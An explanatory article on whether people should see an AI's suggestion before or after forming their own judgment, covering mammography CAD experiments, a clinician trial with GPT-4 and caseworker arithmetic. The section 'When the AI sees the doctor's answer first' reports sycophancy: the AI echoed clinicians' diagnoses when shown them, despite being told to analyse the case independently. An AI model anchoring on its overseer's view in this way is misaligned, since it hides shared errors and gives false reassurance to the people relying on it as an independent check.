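Screening software can mark suspicious spots on every mammogram or wait until the reader asks. Waiting could reduce false alarms, because a bright mark on harmless tissue is hard to ignore. But cancers appear in fewer than 1% of screening images, and people overlook things they rarely encounter. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

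Dratsch and colleagues showed a suggestion with every mammogram, whereas Kunar varied when the software's marks appeared. In each of her two experiments, 20 students whom she had taught to recognise cancers examined 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The marks were in the right place for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20. A quarter of the healthy images also had false marks.

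| When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: immediately | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: on request | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: immediately | 29% | No clear difference |
| Experiment 2: always, after a first reading | 21% | No clear difference |

With marks on request, students raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. They asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. A reader who has overlooked a cancer has no particular reason to ask for help, which is a basic weakness of giving it only on request. When students did ask and the mark was false, they raised more false alarms than when marks appeared immediately. They therefore seem to have raised fewer false alarms overall because they didn't see most of the false marks.

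An earlier study by Hupse and colleagues found that readers detected masses better with marks on request. Kunar points out that cancers were common in that study and that readers saw some images more than once.

Showing the marks after a first reading worked best overall, but students sometimes dismissed a correct mark. When the mark pointed to the cancer, they missed 11% of cancers if it appeared after a first reading, compared with 6% if it appeared immediately. The advantage of waiting came from cases where the mark was in the wrong place, so it would probably shrink with more accurate software.

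d' was about the same in both arrangements. Students reported cancers more readily when they read the image first (their c was lower), which would normally also produce more false alarms. Kunar calls the results puzzling. Results from students looking for artificially inserted cancers are also a limited guide to what radiologists would do. According to Kunar, American regulators already require radiologists to read the image alone before viewing the marks.

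### A trial with 70 clinicians

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in general medicine. Seventy American clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some could see the analysis of a customised GPT-4 system from the start. Others first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them.

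| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The scores, which the paper describes as diagnostic accuracy, come from a 19-point marking scheme covering possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. They are not the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly.

Clinicians scored significantly higher with either order than with ordinary resources. Those who saw the AI's view first scored three points higher than those who saw it second, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

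The 75% is the average for the first answers of clinicians in the AI-second group, so their rise to 82% could include some benefit from looking at the case again. These clinicians were more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case (688 seconds against 631), a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

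An AI that outscores unaided clinicians is likely to help them most when they see its answer early. The trial provides much less evidence about which order helps clinicians catch the AI's errors, because it did not vary whether the AI was right.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer first

The AI in the trial also anchored on the clinician. In the AI-second group, it received the case together with the clinician's answers. It was told to analyse the case independently, but it often repeated the clinician's view.

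In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human preferences can encourage. The analysis was unplanned, and the 3% is surprisingly low, since clinicians in the AI-first group could read the AI's suggestions before writing their own.

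An AI that repeats the overseer's view is a weaker check. Suppose caseworkers are right about 800 of 1,000 claims, and an AI that hasn't seen their answers is right about 90% of claims. If there are only two possible decisions and the mistakes are unrelated, the two agree on 740 claims, including 20 that both get wrong. Now suppose the AI sees the caseworker's answer and switches to it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. The two then agree on 870 claims, including 110 that both get wrong. Agreement would be more common and so look more reassuring, but it would hide more than five times as many errors.

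The software can easily prevent this by giving the AI only the case, saving its answer, and revealing it after the overseer has answered. The AI can work at the same time as the overseer, so the overseer need not spend any extra time.

### Who settles a disagreement

When the caseworker and the AI in this example judge the claims separately, they disagree on 260, and the AI is right about 180 of those. A caseworker who never changes their mind makes 800 correct decisions, while one who always defers to the AI makes 900, the same number the AI would make alone. To do better than that, whoever settles the disagreements has to be right in more than 69% of them.

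People often find it difficult to judge when to override an AI. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding that AI at random would have been only slightly worse, introducing three errors for each one it corrected.

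People's tendency to cling to their first answers is therefore a serious objection, but mainly to letting the same person make the final decision without further help. The office could send disagreements to a colleague who has not committed to an answer, as Agudo and colleagues suggest. That would mean a second review of 260 claims in 1,000. It would take less work to have the caseworker check something specific before closing the claim, such as whether the dates of birth match. Neither option would catch the 20 claims on which the caseworker and the AI make the same mistake.

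If the AI is much more accurate than the overseer and its errors do little harm, showing its answer first is probably better. Asking for the overseer's answer first makes more sense when the AI's errors are serious and the overseer can often detect them unaided.

### When the extra step becomes routine

Overseers who have to answer before seeing the AI's view every day may stop taking that first answer seriously, just as habituation leads people to click through approval prompts. If they know the AI's answer will follow, they can enter a quick guess and rely on the AI to catch their mistakes. The form that Fogliato and colleagues used had "no" already selected for every finding, so a hurried radiologist could have submitted a provisional answer without looking for any of them.

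Some evidence supports this "safety net" effect. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched less of an image if they knew the software's marks would appear afterwards. The students in her own study still missed fewer cancers in that arrangement, across 1,000 images and about two hours. They spent an average of 1.25 seconds on the first reading and 0.5 seconds on the second, so the second reading added little time but can't have involved much searching. She doesn't report whether the benefit shrank as the session went on.

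The other experiments were too short to settle the question. Participants answered 24 scored questions about meals, judged three or nine defendants, or spent an hour on medical cases. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see repeatedly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that follow people over repeated use.

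An organisation that records first answers can check for this decline itself. If first answers to claims with planted errors become less accurate over several months, caseworkers are probably putting less effort into them. The organisation could then withhold the AI's answer on a random tenth of claims and tell caseworkers in advance. Because they would not know which claims would come without the AI's answer, they would have a reason to treat every first answer as final.
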